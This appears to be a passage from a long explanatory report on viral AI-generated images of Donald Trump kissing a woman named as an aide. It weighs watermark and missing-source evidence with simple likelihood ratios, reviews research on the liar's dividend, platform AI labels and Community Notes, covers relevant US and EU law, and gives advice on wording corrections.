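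Novak thinks the December images are fake because both versions carry OpenAI's watermark, the woman doesn't look like Harp, no reliable source has confirmed the scene, and nobody has reported Harp playing golf with Trump. He relies most on the lack of a reliable source, because fact-checkers had just found the same watermark in Ro Khanna's real family photo.

Two of these reasons concern Harp, but the woman's face alone is enough to tell whether she is Harp. If she isn't, it doesn't matter whether Harp plays golf.

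Only the watermark and the missing confirmation bear on whether Trump kissed some other woman.

### When missing coverage counts as evidence

In May 2026, an X account posted a picture of Trump bowing to Xi Jinping as they shook hands at a summit in Beijing. *FAKE Photo Shows Trump Bowing To Xi As They Shake Hands* (Payne, 2026) pointed to unnaturally blended fingers and the lack of any credible news report of a bow. The lack of reports is close to proof in this case because the handshake was widely recorded. Soch Fact Check, another fact-checking organisation, found verified photographs of it, Sky News coverage and a White House livestream, and saw no bow in any of them.

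A lack of news reports is stronger evidence that a scene is fake when the press would have been more likely to cover the real event. If real events of some kind have a 99% chance of getting into the news, only 1% of them go unreported, while events that never happened practically always go unreported. The lack of reports then multiplies the odds of a fake (the chance that the scene is fake divided by the chance that it is real) by about 100. If real events have only a 30% chance of coverage, 70% go unreported, and the lack of reports multiplies the odds by about 1.4.

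A kiss on a golf course is closer to the second case. Reporters who travel with Trump usually wait elsewhere while he plays, and a private club can keep strangers out. If no picture had ever circulated, the absence of news about a kiss would be almost no evidence that it hadn't happened.

If nobody comes forward to confirm a picture, their silence counts more against it once it has gone viral. The photographer of a real picture could sell the original, and journalists have a reason to look for the photographer and anyone else who may have been on the course that day. The silence still isn't decisive, because a club employee who took the picture might keep quiet to avoid being fired.

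How long people have been looking also matters. By 1 December, the September images had been online for eleven weeks without a photographer coming forward, but the December images had been online for only five days, most of them over a holiday weekend. Novak also doesn't describe a search of agency photographs like The Daily Beast's in September, so his main reason is weaker for the December images than it would be for the September ones.

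### The watermark in numbers

Nobody has measured how many AI-generated images or real photographs carry a readable watermark, so the figures in this example are assumptions. Suppose only 40% of AI-generated images carry one, since many come from tools that don't add one. Suppose a checker also flags 2.1% of real photographs: 2% because somebody edited them with an AI tool, and 0.1% by mistake.

Out of 1,000 AI-generated images and 1,000 real photographs, the checker then flags 400 AI-generated images and 21 photographs. A flagged picture has a 95% chance of being AI-generated (400 out of 421). The same calculation in odds is:

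odds after the flag = odds before × (40% / 2.1%) ≈ odds before × 19

Statisticians call the 19 a likelihood ratio. It turns even odds into 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. A viewer who started at 10% would move to 68%, and one who started at 90% would move above 99%.

It seems reasonable to start with a more than 50% chance that an anonymous picture of a president in a scandal is fake. But a viewer who starts at 90% because no credible source has published it has already counted Novak's main reason and can't count it again later.

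The 2% figure for AI editing is the assumption most likely to go out of date. The table changes only that figure.

| Real photographs marked through AI editing | A flag multiplies the odds by | Chance that a flagged picture is AI-generated, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19 | 95% |
| 5% | 7.8 | 89% |
| 10% | 4.0 | 80% |
| 20% | 2.0 | 67% |
| 40% | 1.0 | 50% |

The flag is useless in the last row. Wider watermarking by AI companies would help only to a limited extent. If every AI-generated image carried a readable mark, the multiplier would be two and a half times as high, but a rise in AI editing from 2% to 20% would cut it to about a tenth of its value.

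The right comparison is also with other sensational, low-quality photographs, not with all photographs. People may be more inclined to sharpen a blurry picture of a politician than a holiday snapshot, and Mykhailo Rohoza says he sharpened the September picture, so 2% may already be too low for pictures like these.

### Findings that share a cause

The odds should be multiplied again for a further finding only if it is independent of the earlier ones. Novak got a flag for both December versions, but somebody may have made one from the other, and the copy would usually keep the watermark whether the scene was AI-generated or a real photograph that had been through ChatGPT. It would then be wrong to multiply 19 by 19 to get 361, which would raise the chance from 95% to 99.7%. The second flag helps to rule out a checker's mistake, but that was already the least likely explanation.

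The jumbled lettering on Trump's hat is a less obvious case. Suppose such lettering appears in 30% of AI-generated images, 30% of AI-edited photographs and 1% of other photographs. If 2% of real photographs are AI-edited, about 1.6% of all real photographs have jumbled lettering. Taken alone, the lettering would then multiply the odds that the image is AI-generated by about 19, the same as the watermark.

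But most real photographs with a watermark are AI-edited, and those often have jumbled lettering too. Of 10,000 AI-generated images, 4,000 have the watermark, and 1,200 of those also have jumbled lettering. Of 10,000 real photographs, 210 have the watermark, and about 60 of those also have jumbled lettering. So 95.2% of the pictures with both features are AI-generated (1,200 of 1,260), compared with 95.0% of all pictures with the watermark. The lettering on the hat therefore adds almost no evidence beyond the watermark.

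The missing confirmation is more independent evidence, because the lack of a photographer doesn't follow from a mark in the file. It isn't fully independent, since someone who altered a real photo may want to hide the original. If confirmation is three times as likely to be missing for an AI-generated image as for a real photograph, the odds that the image is AI-generated rise from 19:1 to 57:1, or 98%. Including ZeroGPT's verdict of "real" leaves the result at about 98% if ZeroGPT is about as accurate as the average detector in Yu and colleagues' test. With AI editing at 20% instead of 2%, the result falls to 83%.

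These percentages are no more exact than the assumptions behind them. Novak's "almost certainly fake" is a fair summary if AI editing of such pictures is fairly rare. If it is common, the case depends much more on whether anybody produces an original.

### The White House statement

The White House also denied that the September images were real. A White House official told The Daily Beast on 16 September, "This is clearly a fake photo," according to Raw Story. The White House emailed the same sentence to Nover and Waldvogel and blamed "Democrats who have nothing of substance so instead they peddle fake images".

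The White House was right that the picture was fake, but the passages that the two articles quote give no evidence, such as a record of where Trump and Harp had been. By then, Snopes had found OpenAI's watermark in the clear version and journalists had pointed out the sixth finger, so the denial gave them nothing new to check.

There is some evidence that critics of Trump helped spread the picture. Keith Edwards, who used it as a thumbnail, is a left-wing influencer, and Rohoza's post made fun of the "guardians of 'Christian family values'". But the White House made a claim about the picture's source, writing that it was "coming from Democrats". Edwards and Rohoza both say they found it online, and Shayan Sardarizadeh of the BBC could not work out who had posted it first. Nothing published so far connects the maker to the Democratic Party.

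The White House could still be right about who was to blame, since a fake that embarrasses a Republican president may well come from a political opponent. But it may also come from someone who wants views or someone who is joking, as Rohoza said he was. The White House published no evidence for its accusation, so it appears to have been guessing.

### The liar's dividend

A politician can call a picture fake whether or not it is. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage that a guilty person gains from the existence of convincing fakes. Warnings about fakes can help liars as well as viewers. According to a summary of their argument by the Brennan Center, a policy institute, people who learn how realistic deepfakes have become also find it easier to believe someone who falsely calls a real recording AI-generated.

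Hany Farid made a related point to Nover and Waldvogel about the kiss pictures, calling the damage "death by a thousand cuts" because general distrust of pictures means that "nothing has to be real". On this view, even a fake that journalists expose within days makes the next false denial a little more believable.

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five studies with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether the dividend exists, according to their own account for Brookings. Participants either read about or watched a video of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. The researchers chose politicians who were no longer active so that the studies wouldn't affect an election.

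In most of the studies, participants then saw either no response or a made-up statement in which the politician called the story false. The politician either stressed that nobody can know what is true any more or accused political opponents of spreading the story. Participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and give money to the politician.

Against a written story, both versions raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations, a modest effect but a notable one for a single short statement. In the first study, about 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a false claim of misinformation. The claim also won over some supporters of the other party.

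Video was much harder to explain away. In the first study, in February 2021, neither blaming opponents nor talking of uncertainty helped the politician. In a repeat in November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, but talking of uncertainty again had no effect. Williamson writes in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability* that a false claim of fake news works better for a politician than an apology or silence, but less well when there is video.

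It is less clear why claiming misinformation works. Support for the politician rose without a consistent fall in belief in the story, although Chesney and Citron argued that such claims would make people less sure the scandal happened. Some participants may have liked a politician who fought back. In the one study that compared them, a plain denial did about as well as a claim of misinformation, so part of the benefit may come from the denial itself.

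The White House statement about the September images resembles the version that blamed opponents, the only one that ever worked against video in these studies. The similarity doesn't make the statement a lie, and the studies didn't test still pictures. The studies are also dated, because in early 2021, 22% of the participants hadn't heard of deepfakes, and nobody could yet make a realistic picture of a president by typing a sentence into ChatGPT.

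A newer experiment suggests that video may no longer offer much protection. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two US state politicians slurring their words, along with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read a made-up statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake. After the deepfake claim, they rated the politician's leadership ability at a little over 4 out of 7, compared with about 3 after the apology, and were more inclined to think the video had been manipulated.

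The comparison with an apology may overstate the effect. An apology confirms that the video is real and that the politician did something wrong, so it is bound to hurt. Without a group that saw no response, Grohmann and colleagues can't separate how much lying helped from how much confessing hurt. In their analysis, greater doubt about the video accounts for only about a sixth of the difference in ratings (0.20 of 1.22 points). The participants, mostly students, took part in early 2024 and judged politicians they were unlikely to know. People have much firmer opinions about Trump, so one more denial might change them less.

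### Trump's own claims about AI

Trump has called real material AI-generated at least once. In September 2025, a video showed someone throwing dark bags out of an upper window of the White House. Officials told reporters that a contractor was doing regular maintenance. Hours later, a Fox News reporter showed Trump the video. Fortune (2025) reports that he answered, "That's probably AI-generated," and said the bulletproof windows don't open. He added, "If something happens really bad, just blame AI."

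The video is an odd example of the liar's dividend, even though the remark sounds like a description of it. The official explanation was harmless, so Trump had little to gain from lying, and he may have believed what he said about the windows. His account of the video differed from his staff's, and here the staff were the better source. Their confirmation was stronger evidence than an ordinary denial because officials have little reason to confirm an awkward video that isn't real.

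An earlier case more closely resembles the September denial. In February 2024, Trump complained that "the Fake News" had used AI to make an unflattering picture of him playing golf. According to PetaPixel's *Trump Claims Unflattering Image of Him Playing Golf Was AI-Generated*, the picture was at least six years old, and somebody had made it by pasting Trump's head onto a 2017 photograph of the golfer John Daly. Trump was right that the picture was fake but wrong about how it was made, and he offered no evidence that the press was behind it. According to the same article, he had previously shared an AI image of himself praying, with six fingers on each hand.

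He has continued to post such pictures as president. Many are obvious fantasies, such as the AI images of Trump as the pope and as Superman that PolitiFact mentions. In the summer of 2026 he shared a doctored picture of Barack Obama's presidential library with a large bag of garbage on top (CP24, 2026). Hardly anyone would take these for photographs, so they are weak evidence of whether his word can be trusted on a realistic picture.

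A picture from January 2026 is more troubling, because it was realistic and the White House posted it. Officers in Minnesota had arrested the civil rights lawyer Nekima Levy Armstrong for allegedly disturbing a church service during a protest. Fortune (2026) reports that the homeland security secretary's account posted the original photograph, and the White House account then posted an altered version that showed her crying. Khaleej Times' *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears* (2026) adds that the White House didn't disclose the change when it posted the picture and later acknowledged it only indirectly.

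### The altered photo with Xi Jinping

On 24 September, eight days after the White House called the kiss picture fake, Trump posted a realistic altered picture on Truth Social. It shows him standing upright and saluting as a military aircraft passes overhead during the welcome for Xi, who had arrived at Joint Base Andrews in Maryland the day before.

In *Trump delte manipuleret billede*, an article in the Danish newspaper B.T., Madsen (2026) compares the posted picture with press photographs. In the originals, Trump grimaces as the bomber flies over. He wore gloves at the ceremony, but one seems to be missing from the posted picture. The aircraft, Xi's appearance and parts of the background also differ.

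ntv's *Trump soll Staatsbesuchs-Foto mit KI manipuliert haben* (2026) also reports that experts assume somebody used AI. *Trump vuelve a publicar una imagen falsa editada con IA*, Artuch's (2026) fact-check for the Spanish public broadcaster RTVE, concludes that AI was involved. The evidence that somebody altered the picture is much stronger than any available for the kiss, because press photographers and cameras recorded the same welcome, so a checker can see that Trump's expression has changed without relying on a watermark.

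It is less certain that the picture shows Harp. According to gen-ai.news's summary of another PetaPixel report, analysts found inconsistent lighting, skin tone and edges around a woman who appears to be Harp and to have replaced an official. Madsen says the woman behind Trump has been identified as Monica Crowley, the US chief of protocol, but that her face and clothes look different in Trump's version.

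Somebody may have put Harp into the scene on purpose, or an AI tool may have redrawn the whole photograph and accidentally turned Crowley, who is also blonde, into a woman who resembles Harp. The missing glove and the changes to Xi and the background fit the second explanation, because nobody had an obvious reason to request them. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump posts AI generated image showing altered Xi Jinping arrival scene* notes that Harp often stands near Trump at public events, which fuelled speculation that she was the woman in the picture. Her frequent presence is a reason to expect her there, but it does not identify the woman. Posts about the September kiss relied on the same kind of expectation.

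The Jerusalem Post also points out that Melania Trump and Xi's wife, Peng Liyuan, were at the ceremony but can't be seen in the posted picture. They may have been cropped out or hidden behind someone, so their absence alone doesn't prove the picture was edited.

Nobody has established who altered the picture. The Jerusalem Post reported on 25 September that neither Trump nor the White House had commented on it. Trump may have shared it without knowing or caring that it was altered. Whether or not he knew, a realistic picture on his account isn't reliable evidence of what happened, even when the event itself was real.

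### How much the denial should count

A denial is evidence that a picture is fake only if the White House is more likely to deny fake pictures than real ones. Suppose it would deny 95% of fake pictures and 80% of real ones. A denial would multiply the odds of a fake by about 1.2, raising a viewer's estimate of the probability from 50% to 54%. If the White House would deny only 5% of real pictures, the multiplier would be 19, and a denial would be as informative as the watermark in the first example.

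Nobody has counted such denials, and a few memorable cases aren't enough to estimate a rate. But there are good reasons to think both figures are high. People who appear in a fake have a strong incentive to object to it. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, found in an experiment with 2,085 people that fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal damaged politicians' reputations, while text-only fakes did not. Fact-checks reduced the damage. In another experiment, described by PsyPost, fact-checks made people less likely to believe a fake video but didn't undo their bad feelings about the politician.

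Studies of the liar's dividend show that guilty people also have a reason to deny. A denial does little to distinguish the guilty from the innocent when both would deny.

A denial is more useful when it includes details others can check. The September posts placed the kiss at Trump's golf course in Ireland over a particular weekend. The White House could have said when he was on the course and who was with him, for reporters to compare with their own records. That would have tested the claim about Ireland, but not whether the picture came from somewhere else. Khanna's explanation of his family photo was more convincing than a bare denial because he also posted a version without the watermark.

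The White House turned out to be right about the September picture, but that doesn't make its statement better evidence. The verdict rests on other findings and would be the same if the White House had said nothing. Being right about the picture also doesn't support the claim about Democrats, which needs separate evidence of who made the picture.

The denial isn't evidence that the picture was real, either. It would be only if the White House were more likely to deny a real picture than a fake one, and nobody has shown that it is.

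## Labelling and correcting the images on social media

The first press corrections of the September picture appeared within a day, before the White House had responded, but the picture kept spreading.

### Reach and the first corrections

Mykhailo Rohoza said his own post got more than 10 million views, the highest figure anyone has given for a single copy. X counts a view each time it shows a post to a logged-in user, so the total can include the same person more than once, as well as people who scrolled past without believing the image. For all copies on all platforms, Nover and Waldvogel say only that the images got millions of views. Nobody has published a figure for the December images.

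The earliest known press correction appeared on the Mexican news site SDP Noticias at 13:51 UTC on 15 September, 15 hours after Rohoza's post. Grande (2026), in *La foto viral de Donald Trump besando a Natalie Harp*, pointed to the six fingers and treated the blurry version as a copy of the same image. Grande also mentioned social media users who said detection tools had flagged the picture, so some users were checking it before most newsrooms did. Novak's more cautious article followed about seven and a half hours later.

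The blurry version took longer to check. According to Bored Panda's *White House Finally Responds To Viral Image*, Hany Farid told Snopes that the sharp version was clearly AI-generated but the blurry one was "inconclusive". Firmer evidence came only on Thursday, when Shayan Sardarizadeh described a blurry copy that Google's checker had flagged.

In December, Novak published his check nearly five days after the earliest known X post. Lead Stories had taken only a day to check the similar pictures on USAtoss.

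### Labels on X, Instagram and Threads

No published account mentions a platform label or a Community Note on either set of pictures. There may still have been some, since reporters don't always mention labels and a platform can add one after an article appears. But Nover and Waldvogel discuss how hard such images are to moderate, and a label on the viral post would have been an obvious detail to include.

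X could have acted against the pictures under its general rule on deceptive media, but the rule doesn't commit it to labelling them. Twitter's *Synthetic and manipulated media policy* (2023) banned deceptive media likely to cause "widespread confusion on public issues", among other harms, and said that the company "may" label misleading posts. X Corp.'s *California Terms of Service Report* states that the company later merged this rule into a broader policy on authenticity without changing its wording.

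X also has a "Made with AI" label, which users can add themselves and X sometimes adds automatically. Roboin's *Why is "Made with AI" automatically added to my X posts?* (2026) tested one picture each from ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and X labelled only the one from ChatGPT. The internal name of X's notification contains "C2PA", so X probably reads Content Credentials. But it can't simply label every picture that has them, because the Gemini picture should have had them too. The test was also very small, with only three pictures.

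If X still worked this way in September and Rohoza uploaded the file exactly as ChatGPT produced it, X might have labelled his post automatically.

The other measures X announced in 2026 would have done little here:

- In January, Elon Musk promoted an "edited visuals warning", but PetaPixel's *Elon Musk Announces ‘Manipulated Media’ Label on X Images* (2026) notes that details were scant.
- In March, X introduced what Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* calls its first rule requiring anyone to disclose AI content. It covers war videos from users who earn money on the site. The Times of Israel's *X to crack down on AI-generated war footage* points out that it leaves out photos and most users.
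- On 11 November, Hutchinson (2026), in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, reported that X was testing an automated way to detect and tag AI posts. That was two weeks before the December images appeared, and nobody has reported whether the test reached them.

Meta, which owns Instagram and Threads, can require a label on realistic AI video and audio on both platforms, but the requirement "does not apply to images". Someone who posted the kiss on Threads without a label did not break Meta's labelling rule. Meta's systems may still label an image if they detect AI. EMARKETER's *Instagram’s optional AI creator tags offer voluntary disclosure amid detection gaps* describes a newer label, also voluntary, for accounts that post AI content.

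Meta's automatic detection performed badly in this year's only direct test of Instagram with known AI images. A reporter for Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms in early 2026. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Indicator's October 2025 audit found labels on 169 of 516 posts across the same platforms. Neither audit included X or Threads.

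The IPTC, which maintains a widely used standard for information in photo files, explains that a file can be marked as AI-generated either in an ordinary photo-information field or inside its Content Credentials. Meta's own generator uses the ordinary field, and Instagram apparently reads only that field. OpenAI puts the mark inside the Content Credentials. A kiss picture uploaded straight from ChatGPT would therefore probably have gone unlabelled on Instagram, even with its Content Credentials intact. Meta's Oversight Board (2026), which reviews the company's content decisions, has also criticised Meta over reports that it applies the Content Credentials standard inconsistently, even to output from its own AI tools.

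None of these tests shows a platform reading SynthID, the mark that survived in the circulating copies. Lack of access is a poor excuse for not checking OpenAI's marks, because on 31 July, six weeks before the first picture spread, OpenAI announced a way for outside software to use its checker automatically. A platform that used the checker would still have to word its label carefully, because it would also flag Ro Khanna's family photo.

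California law may require some of this. From 1 January 2027, a 2025 amendment to the state's AI Transparency Act will require large platforms to detect standard provenance data in files and show it to users. This would help only with files that still contain that data.

### How X chooses which notes to show

X doesn't write Community Notes or put them to a simple majority vote. It looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful:

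1. A contributor writes a correction, normally with a link to a source. Contributors first have to earn this right by rating other people's notes. X also lets approved AI programs draft notes.
2. Other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0.
3. Software estimates how much of each rating reflects the note and how much reflects the rater's outlook.
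4. If the note's own part is high enough, X shows it to everyone. It can disappear again if later ratings change the result.

Stefan Wojcik and colleagues described the method in *Birdwatch* (2022), named after the programme's original title. The software predicts each rating as:

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall average, i_u is how generous the rater usually is, and i_n is how helpful the note is after accounting for the other terms. The two f values place the rater and the note on a scale that the software works out from past ratings. The software isn't given anyone's party, but the scale often resembles a political one. In the basic version, a note needs an i_n of at least 0.40.

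Suppose a note on the kiss picture blames Democrats for it. Of 100 raters, 90 are on one side of the scale (f_u = +1), and 81 of them find the note helpful. Only one of the 10 on the other side (f_u = −1) does, so 82% of all raters approve. But the average rating is 0.9 on one side and 0.1 on the other. The software attributes the midpoint, 0.5, to things both sides share, and each side's 0.4 distance from it to outlook. If μ and i_u add up to 0.2, i_n is 0.3, which is too low for the note to be shown.

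A second note says only that the hand has six fingers, and 70% of each side find it helpful. The midpoint is 0.7, so i_n is 0.5 and X shows the note, although its approval is lower. The real software also pulls all these values towards zero, so a note with few ratings is less likely to be shown.

This protects against one side outvoting the other, but it is slow, and often no note appears. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas examined about 1.76 million notes written up to early 2025 and found that more than 90% never reached the public. Agreement also doesn't prove that a note is correct, as the mistaken note on Khanna's photo shows.

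A contributor can attach a note to the image itself, and X then shows it on other posts that its software recognises as containing the same image. A note on the clear September picture could have covered many copies, though the software might not have matched the blurry version to it.

Meta ended its US fact-checking programme in 2025 and, as Robinson reports in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, started its own version of community notes. The article quotes a researcher who finds that people sceptical of fact-checkers tend to give these notes more weight.

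### What notes and labels change

In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), Isaac Slaughter and colleagues followed about 40,000 posts for which somebody had proposed a note. They compared each post that received a note with similar posts that didn't. After a note appeared, reposts were about 46% lower than expected and views about 14% lower.

Over a post's whole life, the effect was much smaller, with a little over 11% fewer reposts and about 6% fewer views, because most of the spreading happened before the note appeared. A note with this average effect would have reduced the 10 million views of Rohoza's post by roughly 600,000.

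Yuwei Chuai and colleagues found a larger effect in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024). Across about 238,000 posts, notes cut further spread by 62% and roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post. The two studies use different comparisons, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Both found that notes often arrive too late, and neither measured what readers believed.

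For *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* (2024), Chiara Drolsbach and colleagues showed 1,810 Americans 36 posts, some with a bare warning and others with a note that explained the problem. People on both sides of politics trusted the notes more, mainly because of the explanation. A note reading "count the fingers on the right hand" should therefore be trusted more than a label reading "fake".

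Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the label "AI-generated" on news headlines with 4,976 people in the US and Britain, in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024). The label made people rate headlines as less accurate and less worth sharing, even when the headlines were true or written by a person. The effect was a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false. Participants assumed that AI had written the labelled headlines entirely, much as X users assumed that AI had made all of Khanna's photo.

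Partial labelling can also mislead people, because they may take a missing label as a sign that a post is genuine. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues described this in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). In one of their experiments, with 1,568 participants, people who saw no warnings would have considered sharing 29.8% of false headlines. Among people who saw warnings on some false headlines, the figure was 16.1% for false headlines with a warning and 36.2% for false headlines without one.

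That experiment used text, but Sandra Höltervennhoff and colleagues found a similar problem with pictures in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (2025), a survey of more than 1,300 people in the US and the EU. Labels on AI-generated images made both true and false claims less believable. Once labels were in use, participants also found false claims more believable when they came with real, unlabelled photographs.

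The same could happen with an unlabelled AI-generated picture of a kiss in a feed where other pictures carry labels. At Instagram's 14%, many users may see labels too rarely to infer anything from a missing one. The problem would be worse on a platform that labels most AI images but misses the deceptive ones.

### What the law requires

The US Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish certain intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including computer-made forgeries. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act doesn't cover an image of a clothed kiss, because the image must show nudity, sexually explicit conduct or similar content. Harp might have a claim under state laws on defamation or the use of a person's likeness, though courts broadly protect speech about public affairs.

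Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets different duties for companies that make AI tools and people who use them. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to ensure that software can recognise their tools' output as AI-generated. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, explains that a later regulation gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply, and complains that such marks give an ordinary viewer no information. OpenAI was already marking its images, so this duty would have changed little here. Since 2 August, people who use an AI tool to make a deepfake have also had to disclose that it is artificial. The Act exempts personal, non-professional use, which probably covers Rohoza's edit. The disclosure duty doesn't cover people who only repost a deepfake, so it wouldn't apply to Keith Edwards if his team only found the picture.

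In the EU, the maker of an "evidently" satirical or artistic deepfake still has to disclose it, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. In the US, the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* protects parody of public figures that nobody could reasonably take as fact. Rohoza called his post a joke, but his caption began, "Thirty years ago, a photo like this could have destroyed a politician's career", which treats the picture as real. The White House used a similar defence for its altered picture of a crying protester. In the Associated Press's *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (2026), David Rand of Cornell says that calling the picture a meme seems like an attempt to pass it off as humour.

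### Farid's worry about trust

Farid warned Nover and Waldvogel about "death by a thousand cuts" from many fakes together, so quickly correcting one of them doesn't address his concern. A correction may even add to people's distrust by reminding them how easily pictures can deceive them.

Emma Hoes and colleagues found in experiments with 6,127 people in the US, Poland and Hong Kong that fact-checks and media-literacy tips made people less likely to believe false claims, but also true ones (*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, 2024). The reaction to Khanna's photo looks like the same effect outside the laboratory.

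The reply about the six fingers is the best counterexample, because it gave other users no reason to doubt photographs in general. Grande's article shows that such corrections were circulating within a day.

But this correction relied on an error people could find by counting fingers, and it worked only on the clear version. One user quoted by Bored Panda found the blurry version more convincing and wondered whether anyone could reliably spot a fake after compression. Another argued that the rumours must have some basis whether or not the picture was AI, so correcting the picture would not have changed that person's mind. Nobody measured trust before and after these images, so Farid's claim is untested here, though the fact that people spotted the finger error is weak evidence against it.

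### Wording a correction

*The Debunking Handbook 2020*, by Stephan Lewandowsky, John Cook and colleagues, recommends starting with the fact, mentioning the false claim once, explaining what is wrong with it and then restating the fact. It adds that corrections rarely make people believe a falsehood more, so repeating the claim once is acceptable. The greater risk is introducing a rumour to people who hadn't heard it. That is a good reason not to correct a fake with 200 views, but it mattered little for a post with 10 million.

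Headlines matter most because many people read nothing else. Raw Story's headline said the White House "scrambles" after a "'kissing' photo" goes viral, and the word "fabricated" didn't appear until the first paragraph. Grande's headline mentioned AI only at the end and in the conditional. A headline such as "AI-generated picture of Trump kiss spreads on X" would have put the correction first.

Captions can also repeat the false claim by accident. The caption on Novak's close-up of the hand said it showed "that Natalie Harp has six fingers", although the picture doesn't show Harp. It is safer to write "the woman in the picture" and to name Harp only once, as part of what the posts claimed.

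A correction of the December images might read:

> This picture of Trump on a golf course is almost certainly AI-generated. Both versions carry a hidden mark from OpenAI's tools, and nobody has produced an original photograph. Posts name the woman as a White House aide, but the face doesn't match hers.

"Almost certainly" allows for the small chance that somebody heavily edited a real photograph, and the second sentence is limited to what the watermark can prove.

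If readers need to see the picture, a crop of the hand or the hat is often enough. When the whole scene is necessary, the words "AI-generated" in large letters across the middle work better than a caption, which is lost when somebody saves the image, or a small label in the corner, which is easy to crop out. Linking to an archived copy instead of the live post lets readers check it without adding to the post's views.
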